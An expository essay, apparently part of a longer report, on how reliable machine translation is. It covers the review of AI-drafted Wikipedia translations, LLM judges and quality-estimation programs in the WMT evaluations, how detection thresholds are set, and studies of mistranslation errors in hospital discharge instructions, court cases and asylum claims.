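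Another example in the instructions is the word "squash", which can be *тыква* (a pumpkin) or *кабачок* (closer to a courgette) in Russian. The correct word depends on the variety, which a recipe often names once before using only "squash". A system that translates one sentence at a time may therefore use both words for the same vegetable. Läubli and colleagues pointed out that a rater who sees only one sentence will also miss this kind of error.

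"My teacher is nice" is harder to translate from English into German, because the translator has to choose between *Lehrer* for a man and *Lehrerin* for a woman. A "she" referring to the teacher anywhere in the document would settle the choice. Otherwise, only someone who knows the teacher can tell which is right. A cautious translator might avoid the risk of error by writing *Lehrkraft*, which covers both, but the sentence would then be awkward because the word sounds bureaucratic.

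### Ten thousand Wikipedia articles

The Open Knowledge Association (OKA), a Swiss non-profit, pays translators to copy Wikipedia articles from one language edition to another. An AI system writes the draft, and the translator checks and publishes it. In *Ten thousand translated articles* (2026), on the Wikimedia movement's blog Diff, OKA's founder, Jonathan Zimmermann, reports that 80 translators published about 10,000 articles in three years.

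In late 2025, OKA tracked the corrections to 119 articles in ten language pairs.

- The translators changed 27% of the AI's text before publication.
- Of their corrections, 74% dealt with problems that the AI had introduced and 26% with weaknesses in the original article.
- Between 5% and 6% of the errors altered the meaning.

That last figure is a share of the errors, not of the sentences or articles. An article with 20 errors would contain about one that changed the meaning, and an article with 200 would contain about 11. As in RATE, most of the work went into wording, and a small part of it prevented misinformation. Zimmermann sensibly concludes that nobody should publish such drafts without review.

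OKA could count only the errors that its translators noticed. The 119 articles took 1,068 hours, or about nine hours each. In a job advertisement quoted in 404 Media's *AI Translations Are Adding ‘Hallucinations’ to Wikipedia Articles*, OKA expected 5 to 20 articles from a week of up to 40 hours, which allows at most eight hours per article and possibly only two. The advertisement dates from when OKA had published only about 1,500 articles, and Zimmermann says translators are paid by the hour and have no quotas. Even so, translators may have checked the articles in the study more carefully than most.

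Wikipedia's editors found errors that had survived the review. A draft about the La Bourdonnaye family, a French noble house, cited a page of a book for the family's origins, but the editor Ilyas Lebleu found that the page did not mention the family. Another article, on the French Senate election of 1879, cited unrelated sources in some paragraphs. Lebleu had checked the first few translations on a list rather than searching for bad ones, and found several with swapped sources or unexplained extra sentences.

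Zimmermann replies that editors flagged well under 1% of the 10,000 articles for problems like these. But that counts only complaints, and most of the articles may never have had a reader who compared them with the original and looked up the sources. Lebleu's handful of articles is too small a sample to give a rate, but it suggests that more articles have such problems than editors flagged.

In the most serious case, according to Zimmermann, a translator had added material that was not in the source, with an irrelevant citation. He considers this a bad editorial decision rather than a mistranslation, but concedes that the AI draft made the mistake easier to miss. He also reports that LLMs gave translators clearer first drafts than older software did, so they spent less time rewriting clumsy sentences and more time checking facts. That is a benefit if they do check, but some evidently didn't.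 According to Mynavi News' *WikipediaでAI翻訳のミス続出、5回でブロックされる新ルールとは* (2026), OKA had not tested its recruits' English.

The editors decided not to ban OKA's translations. Under a rule in force since 22 February 2026, an OKA translator who has received four warnings within six months for content that fails verification will be blocked without further warning if another example turns up. Editors may then delete that translator's work unless an editor in good standing takes responsibility for it. The rule does not apply to earlier edits.

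A broader rule followed on 20 March, when volunteers at the English Wikipedia prohibited the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite articles, with some exceptions, as reported in 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. One exception, according to heise online's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated articles, AI may only assist*, lets editors use AI to translate an article from another edition if they know the source language well enough to confirm that the translation is correct. They must also remove any hallucinations and check the original article's sources. This excludes editors who can't read the original, who are the least able to catch translation errors.

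## Attempts to make systems detect their own errors, 2020–2026

Quality estimation programs predict how good a translation is from the source and the translation alone, without a human translation to compare it with. They are meant to pick out the few bad translations when there are too many for people to check. Wikipedia can require an editor who knows both languages to check every translated article, but if a company that translates millions of product listings did the same, its staff would spend nearly all their time reading translations that were fine.

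### From token probabilities to LLM judges

The estimate that takes the least computation is the translation system's average log-probability per token, where a low value may indicate an error. Guerreiro, Voita and Martins found it to be the best reference-free detector of natural hallucinations. In 2020, Marina Fomicheva and colleagues showed that such averages also help predict how people will rate ordinary translations, especially when researchers run the network many times with random parts switched off.

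However, an average log-probability can hide one bad word. Suppose a translated medicine label has 20 tokens, and the dose has a probability of 0.05 while the other 19 tokens have 0.9 each. The average log-probability is −0.25. A harmless sentence in which every token has a probability of 0.75 averages −0.29, so a program that flags the lowest averages would flag the harmless sentence first. Probabilities also don't separate doubt about wording from doubt about meaning. If a network splits its probability between "car" and "automobile", either word gets a low score even though both are safe. A network that has learned to write *Meter* after every number may also give the word a high probability where it is wrong.

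COMETKiwi, from 2022, is a separate network that can score any system's output. It resembles COMET but takes only the source and the translation as input. According to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), its developers trained it on human ratings, largely from WMT's comparisons of 2017 to 2019. It therefore learned mostly from the errors of much weaker translation systems.

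Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used LLMs to judge translations. The LLM receives the source, the translation and written instructions, then marks each faulty phrase and rates its severity, much as a human annotator does under MQM. An editor can then go straight to the suspect words, which a score alone doesn't identify.

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues, 2026) compared LLM judges with professional linguists on 600 English–Russian translations from WMT's 2024 and 2025 tests. It used RATE, the annotation method from the earlier study of WMT's annotators. The table shows how well each checker matched the severe errors that experts marked.

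| Checker | Experts' severe errors found | Reported severe errors that experts also rated severe | Cost per 10,000 translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another expert | 65.3% | 65.3% | $48,920 |
| In-house evaluators | 55.7% | 63.2% | $6,500 |
| WMT's annotators | 26.6% | 62.8% | not given |
| xCOMET-XXL, a trained network | 33.5% | 36.8% | not given |
| GPT-5.4 | 74.7% | 63.5% | $85 |
| Three LLMs combined | 82.0% | 70.6% | $1,720 |

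The LLMs found more of the severe errors that one expert had marked than a second expert did, at a small fraction of the cost. Their reports of severe errors were also about as reliable as the second expert's or better, so they didn't find more simply by marking more text. But the researchers chose the instructions and models by testing them on these same translations, which probably makes the LLMs look somewhat better than they are.

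The judges performed less consistently on other language pairs. For English to German, the combination of three LLMs found 62% of major errors, against 49% for a second human annotator. For English to Chinese, only 9% of the errors the combination reported matched one that the annotators had marked. It seems likely that the LLMs raised many false alarms and that the annotators missed many errors.

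### The WMT evaluations of 2025 and 2026

Every year, WMT tests both translation systems and programs that evaluate translations. In 2025, it compared 48 evaluation programs on the difficult texts from its main translation test. GPT-4.1 was the best at identifying which of two translation systems people had rated higher. It scored 0.849, while COMETKiwi scored 0.526. A perfect score is 1, and guessing would score about 0.5.

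GPT-4.1 was much worse at comparing translations of the same segment than at ranking systems. It scored 0.489 on the segment comparison, while chrF, an older metric that simply counts the letter sequences an output shares with a human translation, scored 0.554. Lavie and colleagues could not fully explain why such old metrics did so well. A company can use a good ranking to choose a system, but deciding whether to publish a particular translation depends on judging individual segments, where GPT-4.1 was weaker.

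The programs did even worse at locating errors. On a scale from 0 to 100 that rewards finding errors without marking correct text, a second human annotator averaged 47.5 when scored against the first, and the best program averaged 13.5. Languages such as Maasai raised the human average a lot, because annotators often marked the whole translation as wrong. For English to Chinese, the second annotator scored only 12.3, not far above the best program's 8.9, so the standard used to judge the programs was very uncertain.

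WMT (2026) repeated the exercise with 21 language pairs, using human scores from the contrastive version of ESA. *Hy-MT3* reproduces the official results for eight priority pairs and adds results from Tencent's own judge, TransRubric, which here ran on Google's Gemini 3.6 Flash.

| Program | Individual translations | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|
| TransRubric | 0.744 | 0.920 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash, official entry | 0.736 | 0.924 |
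| COMET | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| COMETKiwi | 0.426 | 0.724 |

The middle column shows how well differences in the program's scores correlate with differences in the human scores, for pairs of translations that annotators saw on the same screen. TransRubric's correlation is 0.744, which squares to 0.55, so it accounts for about 55% of the variation in the human differences. The rest is some mixture of its own mistakes and human inconsistency. Gemini did nearly as well without Tencent's rubric, so most of TransRubric's performance comes from Gemini.

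In 2025, general LLMs trailed chrF at judging individual translations, but a year later the best were well ahead of it. Between the two tests, WMT changed the texts, the human scoring and the measure of performance, but the 2026 gap is wide enough that LLM judges have very probably improved.

In Tencent's own test on 651 translations, the ten human annotators agreed with the gold preference between two translations 54.7% of the time on average, barely better than chance. All ten were professionals who had majored in English. TransRubric, this time running on two Chinese LLMs, beat seven of them. The comparison may favour the annotators, because experts produced the gold scores by revising the annotators' scores.

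Such low agreement mostly shows how hard it is to rank translations of similar quality. Someone who can't say which of two decent translations is better may still notice a missing "not". Tencent also reports that TransRubric's scores for one translation varied by 3.3 points over ten runs, while ten people's scores varied by 15.6. But the first figure measures how consistent one program is with itself, while the second measures how much people differ from one another. A program can also give consistent scores because it makes the same mistake every time.

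### How a threshold turns a score into a decision

An office that uses quality scores sets a threshold, publishes translations that score above it, and sends the rest to a human translator. WMT illustrates its 2025 task with the Italian *Non parliamo italiano* ("We don't speak Italian"), translated as "I don't speak Spanish!" and scored at 25%. Almost any threshold would catch this error. A higher threshold also catches subtler errors, but it sends more good translations for review.

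In principle, the threshold should depend on what a mistake costs. If p is the probability that a translation is bad, H the harm it would do and C the cost of a review that would catch the error, the office should publish without review when

p × H < C

If a review costs $5 and an error would cause an expected $500 of harm, the system should publish a translation without review only when the chance of an error is below 1%. For a toy catalogue, the harm might be $10, and then even a 40% chance of an error wouldn't justify the review. This calculation requires a score that can be read as a probability, and most quality scores can't be.

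In 2026, WMT added a task in which programs had to label each translated segment as error-free or not, without seeing a human translation. A segment counted as error-free if annotators scored it at least 85 out of 100 and marked no errors in it. Failing to follow an instruction counted as an error. WMT warned entrants to check the threshold of 85 before applying it to scores from other sources.

Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, explain why the threshold is hard to set. Their system uses GPT-5.4 to give each segment a single score, then converts the score to a label. The best threshold for WMT's 2025 data might not be the best for 2026, because the annotators were using a new method. So they looked for instructions whose results changed little when the threshold moved, rather than those that gave the highest peak result. An office has the same problem whenever it changes its translation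 system or starts handling a new kind of text.

### Why most alarms are false

Even a good detector raises mostly false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose an office translates 10,000 segments and 2.2% of them are poor, which is the share Tencent reported for its new model. That makes 220 poor segments and 9,780 acceptable ones. Assume that a detector catches 80% of the poor segments and wrongly flags 10% of the rest:

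poor segments flagged: 0.8 × 220 = 176

acceptable segments flagged: 0.1 × 9,780 = 978

The detector flags 1,154 segments, of which only 15% are poor, and misses 44 poor ones. It is still useful because, by reviewing about a ninth of the text, the office reduces the share of poor segments among those it publishes without review from 2.2% to 0.5%.

Moving the threshold exchanges one problem for the other. The rates in this table are invented, but the pattern is general.

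| Threshold | Poor segments caught | Acceptable segments flagged | Total flagged | Share of flagged segments that are poor | Poor segments let through |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 50% | 2% | 306 | 36% | 110 |
| Medium | 80% | 10% | 1,154 | 15% | 44 |
| High | 95% | 40% | 4,121 | 5% | 11 |

Critical errors are rarer than poor translations, so a larger share of the flags are false alarms. If 10 of the 10,000 segments contain a critical error, the medium threshold catches 8 but also flags 999 others. A reviewer would read about 126 flagged segments for each critical error caught, and could easily stop paying attention. As translation improves and errors become rarer, the share of flags that are correct falls unless the detector also improves.

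The proportion of correct labels is a misleading measure in such cases. The medium threshold labels 89.8% of the segments correctly, while a program that published everything would be right 97.8% of the time. WMT therefore ranks entries by the Matthews correlation coefficient. It multiplies the numbers of the two kinds of correct label, subtracts the product of the two kinds of mistake, and scales the result to lie between −1 and 1:

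(176 × 8,802 − 978 × 44) / √(1,154 × 8,846 × 220 × 9,780) ≈ 0.32

A program that labels at random gets about 0, and so by convention does one that publishes everything.

Lavie and colleagues report how well programs detect very bad translations, defined as those that people scored below 10 out of 100. For each program, they picked the threshold that worked best. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of bad translations caught with the share of flagged translations that were actually bad. The control is a program that sees only the source text, so it can't distinguish a good translation from a bad one.

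| English into | Second human annotator | Best program | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egyptian Arabic | 98% | 84% | 76% |
| Serbian | 86% | 74% | 8% |
| Bhojpuri | 78% | 67% | 18% |
| Icelandic | 46% | 54% | 26% |
| Estonian | 24% | 23% | 14% |
| Russian | 13% | 16% | 13% |

The Arabic score of 84% was only eight points above the control's 76%. The control scored well because so many of the Arabic translations were in the wrong variety of the language that flagging nearly everything worked. For Russian, the second annotator did no better than the control. Scores would be lower in real use, because an office has to set its threshold before it knows which translations are bad.

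### Errors that judges tend to miss

An LLM judge finds fewer errors when it reads more text at once. In *Same evaluation, more tokens*, Domhan and Zhu (2025) had three LLMs check the same translations in pieces of about 100, 500 and 2,700 tokens. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked a whole document, its list of errors averaged about 300 tokens. When it checked the same documents one segment at a time, the combined lists averaged about 1,000 tokens. Domhan and Zhu suspect that the models had rarely encountered tasks that needed such long answers, since 99% of ordinary chatbot replies are shorter than 516 tokens.

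Domhan and Zhu's simplest remedy was to show the model the full document but ask about one sentence at a time. This made the number of reported errors much steadier, especially for GPT-4o, but it can't penalise the omission of an entire sentence, because there is no translated sentence to ask about. For that reason, they recommend further training on examples of different lengths where possible, which also worked for GPT-4o.

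Omissions are difficult for checkers that mark words in the translation, because the missing words aren't there to mark. One team at WMT in 2025 had its LLM insert an empty tag where words were missing. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* describes a program that marks the omitted words in the source instead. Both approaches depend on the LLM detecting the omission. SALTED's older word-matching rule didn't rely on an LLM, but it was too coarse to detect a missing "not".

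FACET has GPT-4.1-mini check each translation three times, for accuracy, fluency and consistent naming, and gives it only the text each check requires. The naming check reads the whole document. It changed about 10% of segment scores but only 0.7% of the error-free labels, partly because the model tracked names poorly over a long text. The other checks found some serious errors, such as a German translation that turned a tradition of making files into a tradition of pilgrims.

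FACET also ranked edited machine output far above human translations made from scratch. In Czech to German and Czech to Vietnamese, the two language pairs that had both types, the edited translations came first and those made from scratch came fifteenth. One explanation is that FACET scores polished texts higher than first drafts. The other is that an LLM judge without a reference gives higher scores to translations that follow the source closely, as edited machine output tends to, and penalises the freer wording of translations made from scratch.

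FACET's scores can't show which of these explanations is correct. The second would be worrying, because an office that used such a judge to compare translators would mark people down for writing naturally. Crowd workers in Freitag and colleagues' study also seemed to prefer literal translations, so the bias would not be new.

WMT's 2025 test also included examples that researchers had designed to fool the programs. Lavie and colleagues report major weaknesses, including systematic gender bias and a tendency to accept fluent text unrelated to the source. COMET had shown the same tendency with unrelated German sentences a year earlier.

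### Writing several drafts and choosing one

A system can also use a judge before anyone sees the translation. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* describes one such system. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 each produce eight translations of a text, with each new one meant to improve on the last. Gemini then compares the translations in pairs, and the system selects the one with the best record. Unlike minimum Bayes risk decoding, this method does not favour a translation merely because it resembles the others.

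An LLM judge's choice between two translations often depends on their order in the prompt, so Gemini compares each pair twice, once in each order. To reduce the number of comparisons, the system finds the best version from each translator, then compares each of these two with the other translator's versions. A text requires 16 translations and 142 comparisons, instead of the 240 needed to compare every version with every other.

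The Amsterdam researchers tested the judge on WMT 2025 translations, with eight versions of each text. A random choice would pick the version people rated highest about 12.5% of the time. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked it 20% of the time for English to Chinese and 36% for English to Russian, and reversing the order of the translations changed its verdict in 10% to 14% of comparisons. The older Gemini 2.5 Flash gave inconsistent verdicts about half the time. The largest version of COMETKiwi picked the top-rated Chinese translation only 14% of the time.

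That is clearly better than chance, but the judge still usually failed to pick the version people liked best. The test also used translations from many different systems. Eight drafts by one model are probably more alike, so choosing among them would help less.

It is hard to say how much better the final translations are. In FACET's ranking, the Amsterdam system has an average of 5.0, GPT-5.5 has 4.6, and Wayfinder, which also combines several outputs and checks the result, has 4.5. On this rough measure, the elaborate systems did about as well as one newer model. The clearest measured benefit is still the repair of suspected hallucinations by Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, which more than doubled the share of correct translations among sentences that had already triggered a warning.

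Popov and colleagues tested a simpler check, in which an LLM reviews its own list of the translation errors it has found. Asking GPT-5.4 to add anything it had missed raised the share of severe errors found from 74.7% to 80.3%, but lowered the share of all reported errors that were correct from 46.2% to 40.5%. When the model could also change its earlier findings, false alarms went back down, but it found only 76.5% of the severe errors.

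Correcting errors was also difficult in the 2025 evaluation. Programs that rewrote faulty translations could improve them but tended to change more than necessary. In a contract, for example, each unnecessary change could introduce a new error.

### Do translators and checkers fail on the same texts?

A second checker is most useful if it catches what the first one missed. In the example with 220 poor segments, each checker misses 20%. If their misses are independent, both miss only 4%, or about 9 segments. If the misses have a correlation of r, the share that both miss is

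0.2² + r × 0.2 × 0.8

With r = 0.5, 12% get through, or 26 segments. With r = 1, the second checker catches no additional errors and all 44 get through.

The results in *Beyond Prompts* suggest that LLM judges are far from independent. GPT-5.4 alone missed 25.3% of severe errors, Claude Opus 4.6 missed 27.8% and Gemini 3.1 Pro missed 32.2%. If their misses were independent, all three would miss the same error only 2.3% of the time, but the report Claude merged from their three reports missed 18%. Some of the difference has other causes, because Claude may have discarded correct findings and some of the experts' "errors" were probably matters of taste that no other reader would mark. But the gap is large enough that the models very likely overlook many of the same errors.

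Using different models helped a little. Popov and colleagues found that three models together caught 82.0% of severe errors, while three runs of one model caught 78.7%. Adding two more models raised the figure only to 84.3% and produced more false alarms. Earlier tests of M2M-100 had a similar result for translation models, with a network from a different family being the better substitute.

Shared training data is a plausible reason that models fail on the same sentences, as LLMs from different companies learn from much of the same web text. If a mistranslation is common on the web, both the translator and its checker may have learned it. But none of these experiments compared checkers that differed only in how much training data they shared with the translator. Another possible reason is that some sentences are difficult for any reader.

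Checkers can also inherit errors from one another. *North Small Translate*, from Cohere, reports that training on human error labels hardly improved the model's ability to detect errors, perhaps because the labels were inconsistent. Cohere used labels from a strong LLM judge instead. Any mistake the judge makes regularly will then appear in the training data as the correct answer.

A translation system can become harder to evaluate when its developers tune it to a particular metric. Lavie and colleagues recalculated the 2025 results without the systems whose developers had probably tuned them to automatic metrics. COMET's score for ranking systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while chrF's hardly changed. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* similarly warns that automatic rankings may favour systems that choose among drafts with a quality estimation program. An office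 that uses one program to choose translations should therefore use a different one to check them.

### Systems that say when they are unsure

François Yvon, a machine translation researcher at France's national research centre, the CNRS, told the BBC in 2026 that the real advance will come when systems can also flag uncertain translations. According to Realtid's *AI översätter en biljon ord i månaden*, which reports the interview, he doubts that translation can become fully reliable while it rests on probabilities, because a translation that is probably right may still be wrong. He sees groups of models that check one another as the next step.

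Таралеж's *Ерата на AI*, another account of the BBC article, gives his example of the French *Il pleut des cordes*, literally "it's raining ropes". A well-trained system will translate this into English as "it's raining cats and dogs", but might not find an equivalent idiom in Indonesian. A warning would be useful there. It would also be useful for "My cousin is a doctor", where a system could report that choosing the Chinese word for "cousin" requires more information about the person.

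The evidence supports Yvon's claim that such warnings are valuable more than the claim that probabilities are the obstacle. Human translators offer no guarantee either, and a system based on probabilities could in principle make very few errors. It matters more whether the system's warnings match its mistakes. Low token probabilities reveal many hallucinations, and LLM judges catch most severe errors. But a system that has learned a wrong pattern won't flag the resulting errors, and a judge with similar training may miss them too.

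The WMT evaluations also do not show that a score means the same thing across languages or kinds of text. Popov and colleagues caution that both LLMs and human experts tend to underrate major errors, and that anyone using a judge to approve translations automatically would first have to correct for this.

Verifying that translations a system labels safe are in fact safe would also be expensive. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of them contain a critical error, experts would have to check about 3,000 and find no critical errors. At the rates in *Beyond Prompts*, that would cost about $14,700 for one language pair and one kind of text. The experts might still miss some errors, since one expert found only 65% of the severe errors that another had marked.

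## Machine translation in hospitals, courts and asylum cases, 2017–2026

On 15 October 2017, a Palestinian construction worker at an Israeli settlement in the West Bank posted a photograph on Facebook of himself beside a bulldozer, with a colloquial Arabic phrase for "good morning" as the caption. Facebook's automatic translator translated the phrase as "attack them" in Hebrew and "hurt them" in English, according to a Haaretz article quoted in Language Log's *"Good morning" considered dangerous*. Israeli police arrested the man on suspicion of incitement.

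Police admitted that the arrest was a mistake, according to *Israeli police arrest Palestinian for 'good morning' Facebook post* (Magid, 2017). Haaretz reported that no officer who could read Arabic looked at the post before the arrest, but police would neither confirm nor deny its account of what happened, according to Arab News' *'Good morning' Facebook post leads to arrest of Palestinian* (2017). Attackers had used bulldozers in the past, so the photograph seemed to support the translation, although it looked threatening only to someone who already believed the caption. The officers discovered the error while questioning the man and released him.

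International Business Times' *Palestinian arrested by Israeli police after Facebook mistranslated his 'good morning' post* reports that Facebook had announced two months earlier that it had switched to neural translation. It is unclear whether the new system caused the error. The Arabic phrases for "good morning to you all" and "hurt them" differ by only one letter. Any Arabic speaker could have corrected the translation in seconds, but the police did not consult one until they had the man in custody.

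### Google Translate in the emergency department

Hospitals provide better evidence of how often such errors happen than a single arrest does, because researchers there have counted errors and judged how much harm they could do. Patients leaving an American emergency department take home written instructions about their medicines, follow-up appointments and warning signs. A doctor often types these in English shortly before the patient goes.

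Khoong, Steinbrook and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Use of Google Translate for Spanish and Chinese Translations*, used Google Translate to translate 100 sets of emergency department discharge instructions into both languages. They deliberately included many sets with medication changes. Bilingual translators then translated the results back into English, and clinicians compared them with the originals.

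| Google Translate's output | Spanish | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences translated accurately | 92% | 81% |
| Sentences that could cause significant harm | 2% (15 of 647) | 8% (50 of 647) |
| Medication instructions that could cause significant harm | 6% (5 of 82) | 16% (13 of 82) |

In medical English, to "hold" a medicine means to stop taking it. One doctor told a patient to hold the kidney medicine until they had spoken to their kidney doctor. In the Spanish translation, "hold" became "keep", and in the Chinese translation it became "keep taking". The clinicians rated both errors as potentially life-threatening. Typing mistakes caused other errors. One doctor typed "low back stain" instead of "low back strain", and the Chinese translation described a spot on the patient's back.

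Only 15 of the study's 65 harmful translations came from sentences with spelling or grammar problems. These counts don't support Kurtzman's claim, in the University of California's announcement of the study, that mistakes in the English caused most of the harmful translations. Better proofreading would have helped, but it would not have prevented the error involving "hold".

The instructions averaged about 6.5 sentences per patient. If the harmful sentences were spread evenly, about 14% of patients would have received at least one in Spanish, and 41% at least one in Chinese. The true shares would be lower if the errors clustered in a few difficult sets of instructions.

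Taira, Kreger and colleagues (2021), in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions*, tested Google Translate on 20 common phrases in seven languages. Volunteers who were native speakers and did not work in health care judged that 94% of the Spanish translations kept the original meaning, as did 90% of the Tagalog, about 82% of the Korean and Chinese, 78% of the Vietnamese, 68% of the Farsi and 55% of the Armenian. Only two people judged the Armenian, so the true figure could be anywhere from about 38% to 71%.

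In Armenian, advice to take ibuprofen for pain became advice to take an anti-tank missile. In Chinese, the blood thinner Coumadin became soybean. The first Farsi worksheet was illegible because the software printed it left to right. A patient would presumably question the anti-tank missile, but the kidney instruction is much more dangerous because it sounds like something a doctor would say.

### Language models and professional translators

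These two studies tested systems that Google has since replaced, and neither compared them with human translators. Several studies published in 2025 and 2026 tested language models, and some also assessed professional translations of the same texts.

The results for Spanish are good. Ray, Kats and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating a Large Language Model in Translating Patient Instructions to Spanish*, had three professional medical translators score 20 sets of children's discharge instructions. On a 100-point MQM scale, OpenAI's GPT-4o and the human translators differed by an average of 1.6 points, well within the researchers' preset 5-point margin. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (2026), reviewers checked 100 sets translated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and flagged only one, for a regional difference in vocabulary. However, finding no dangerous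 errors in 100 sets is still compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%.

Kong, Fernandez and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the accuracy and safety of machine translation* (2025), found that ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated at least 90% of sentences correctly in Spanish and Chinese. In Russian, ChatGPT-4 got about 89% right and Google about 80%, according to the review *Beyond translation*. At most 6% of instruction sets contained a potentially harmful error. Two of these researchers had also worked on the 2019 study, where the comparable figures would be roughly 14% and 41%. The texts and raters differed, but those differences alone are unlikely to explain such a large drop.

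Results for smaller languages were much worse. In *Evaluating human-in-the-loop strategies for artificial intelligence-enabled translation of patient discharge instructions*, Brewster, Tse and colleagues (2025) asked 42 linguists, clinicians and family caregivers to judge translations of 20 texts into six languages. GPT-4o matched professional translators in Spanish and Bengali. In Armenian it scored 2.4 out of 5 for overall quality, compared with 3.6 for the professionals, and it also did badly in Somali. Researchers have usually counted Bengali among the poorly served languages, so its result suggests that the amount of text available online is an unreliable guide to translation quality.

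*Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) found no potentially harmful errors in ChatGPT-4's translations into Albanian, Brazilian Portuguese and Vietnamese, but found some in those by Google Translate and Microsoft Copilot. Each system translated only four texts into the three languages, for a total of 12 translations. A system that makes a potentially harmful error in a fifth of its translations would still produce 12 without one about 7% of the time.

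The most useful comparison with professionals, *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (2025), tested Microsoft's Azure AI Translator, a dedicated translation network. Seattle Children's Hospital preferred it to an LLM after a trial with two documents per language, partly because managers feared that an LLM would hallucinate. Martos, Fields and colleagues divided 34 real sets of instructions into 148 sections, and professional translators graded the machine and human versions without knowing which was which. The table shows how many sections of each version contained an error that could delay care, impair it or harm the patient.

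| Language | Sections, machine | Sections, professional | Whole sets, machine | Whole sets, professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

One translation told parents to check the position of the "test tube" instead of the feeding tube before each meal. Another warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery, where the English had "changes in sensation". More than half of the professionals' Chinese sets contained an error that could affect care. However, many of these errors would only have delayed care, and other graders might have been less strict.

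The hospital probably would not have solved its Somali problem by choosing an LLM of the time. According to Jue, translators at Harborview, another Seattle hospital, found that both ChatGPT and Google Translate invented words in Somali, Amharic and Tigrinya. *Labadain-MedQA* (2026) reports a smaller gap between human and LLM translation for Tetun, a language of East Timor. Medical texts translated by people scored 4.53 out of 5 for accuracy, and those translated by an LLM scored 4.18. Most of the hospital studies used models from 2024. The LLMs of late 2026 score much better on less widely supported languages in Tencent's tests, but none of these studies tested those newer models on discharge instructions.

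#### Spoken translation

Doctors also use translation apps to talk to patients. *Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared Google's app with trained interpreters on 14 passages of doctors' speech from real appointments, with every "um" left in, translated into six languages. The app made a clinically significant error in 33.3% of the translations, compared with 4.8% for the interpreters. The app's rate was 14.3% for Spanish and Vietnamese but 42.9% for Amharic, Arabic, Burmese and Swahili.

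The gap is too wide to dismiss, but its size is uncertain. One researcher checked the app's translations and another checked the interpreters', so a difference in strictness could have affected the result. The clinician who judged the harm did not know whether a passage came from the app or an interpreter, but saw only the passages that the two researchers had marked as wrong. The results for Google's app may also not apply to LLMs. In *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* (2026), ChatGPT was consistently more accurate than Google Translate in 20 hospital consultations.

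All these studies measured potential harm. It is much harder to show that a translation injured someone. The Linguist describes the death of a child in Britain whose family had relied on machine translation to communicate with health staff. The translation may have made it harder for the family to explain their worries and understand advice, but nobody established that it caused the death.

### Errors in specialist documents

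German and English both have plenty of training data, so translating radiology reports between them should be fairly easy. For *Fluent but not fail-safe*, Seibold, Leichenich and colleagues (2026) used DeepL to translate 310 German reports into English in January 2026. Eight radiologists rated 65% of the translations they reviewed as good or excellent, and 11% as poor or unusable.

One report described *Mehrsklerosierung*, an increased hardening of tissue such as bone. DeepL translated this as "multiple sclerosis", a disease of the nervous system. Elsewhere it replaced a joint within a finger or toe with the joint at the base of a toe. Both wrong terms are real medical terms, so a doctor who sees only the English has little reason to doubt them.

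Carol Bereuter, who specialises in medical translation, told the BBC in 2026 that she had seen an AI translation turn the Greek letter μ, which stands for "micro", into "milli", according to Realtid. That error would turn a dose of 50 micrograms into 50 milligrams, a thousand times too much. She thinks such errors have become more dangerous as AI has improved, because the text around them now sounds entirely natural.

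Bereuter's example is one translator's recollection. It is unclear from the Swedish account which system made the error or whether the text reached a patient, so the example is evidence that the error can happen but not that it is common. A pharmacist would probably notice a thousandfold overdose, and a program like SALTED's unit detector could catch it, but a patient measuring out liquid medicine at home has neither safeguard.

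Legal translators have similar complaints. Ariella Baltié told the BBC about two serious errors near the start of one AI translation from French. It rendered *le demandeur*, the claimant in a lawsuit, as "the requester", and turned a phrase identifying a woman by her maiden and married names into a statement that she was getting married.

### Asylum claims and evidence in court

Asylum applicants often have little evidence beyond their own account, so officials and judges look closely for contradictions in it. A mistranslated date or pronoun that would hardly matter in a news article can make an applicant look dishonest.

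TRT World carried a Thomson Reuters Foundation report on a Brazilian man, called Carlos to protect his identity, who spent six months in immigration detention in the United States. Carlos, who cannot read or write, completed his asylum papers by speaking Portuguese into a tablet with a translation app. Samara Zuza, a volunteer translator who later helped him, says the form that went to the court had reversed sentences and the wrong names for his city and state. She believes these errors led to the rejection of his first attempts to get out of detention. That is plausible, but the article cites no ruling that gives this as the reason.

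The link between mistranslation and outcome is clearer in a case that Rest of World reported in 2023. An American court had rejected an Afghan woman's asylum claim because she had said in interviews that she was alone during an event, while her written statement mentioned other people. A translator who checked the documents found that an automatic tool had changed "I" to "we".

Advocates' estimates are much weaker evidence. Ariel Koren founded Respond Crisis Translation, a group that has translated more than 13,000 asylum applications. She told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that one of its translators thought 40% of the Afghan cases he had worked on had run into problems because of machine translation. This is one person's impression, and people whose papers have gone wrong are more likely to seek the group's help, so the figure can't be read as a rate for all Afghan applicants. Nobody outside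 the government knows how often American immigration officials use machine translation, although ProPublica found in 2019 that officials had instructions to use Google Translate to check refugees' social media posts.

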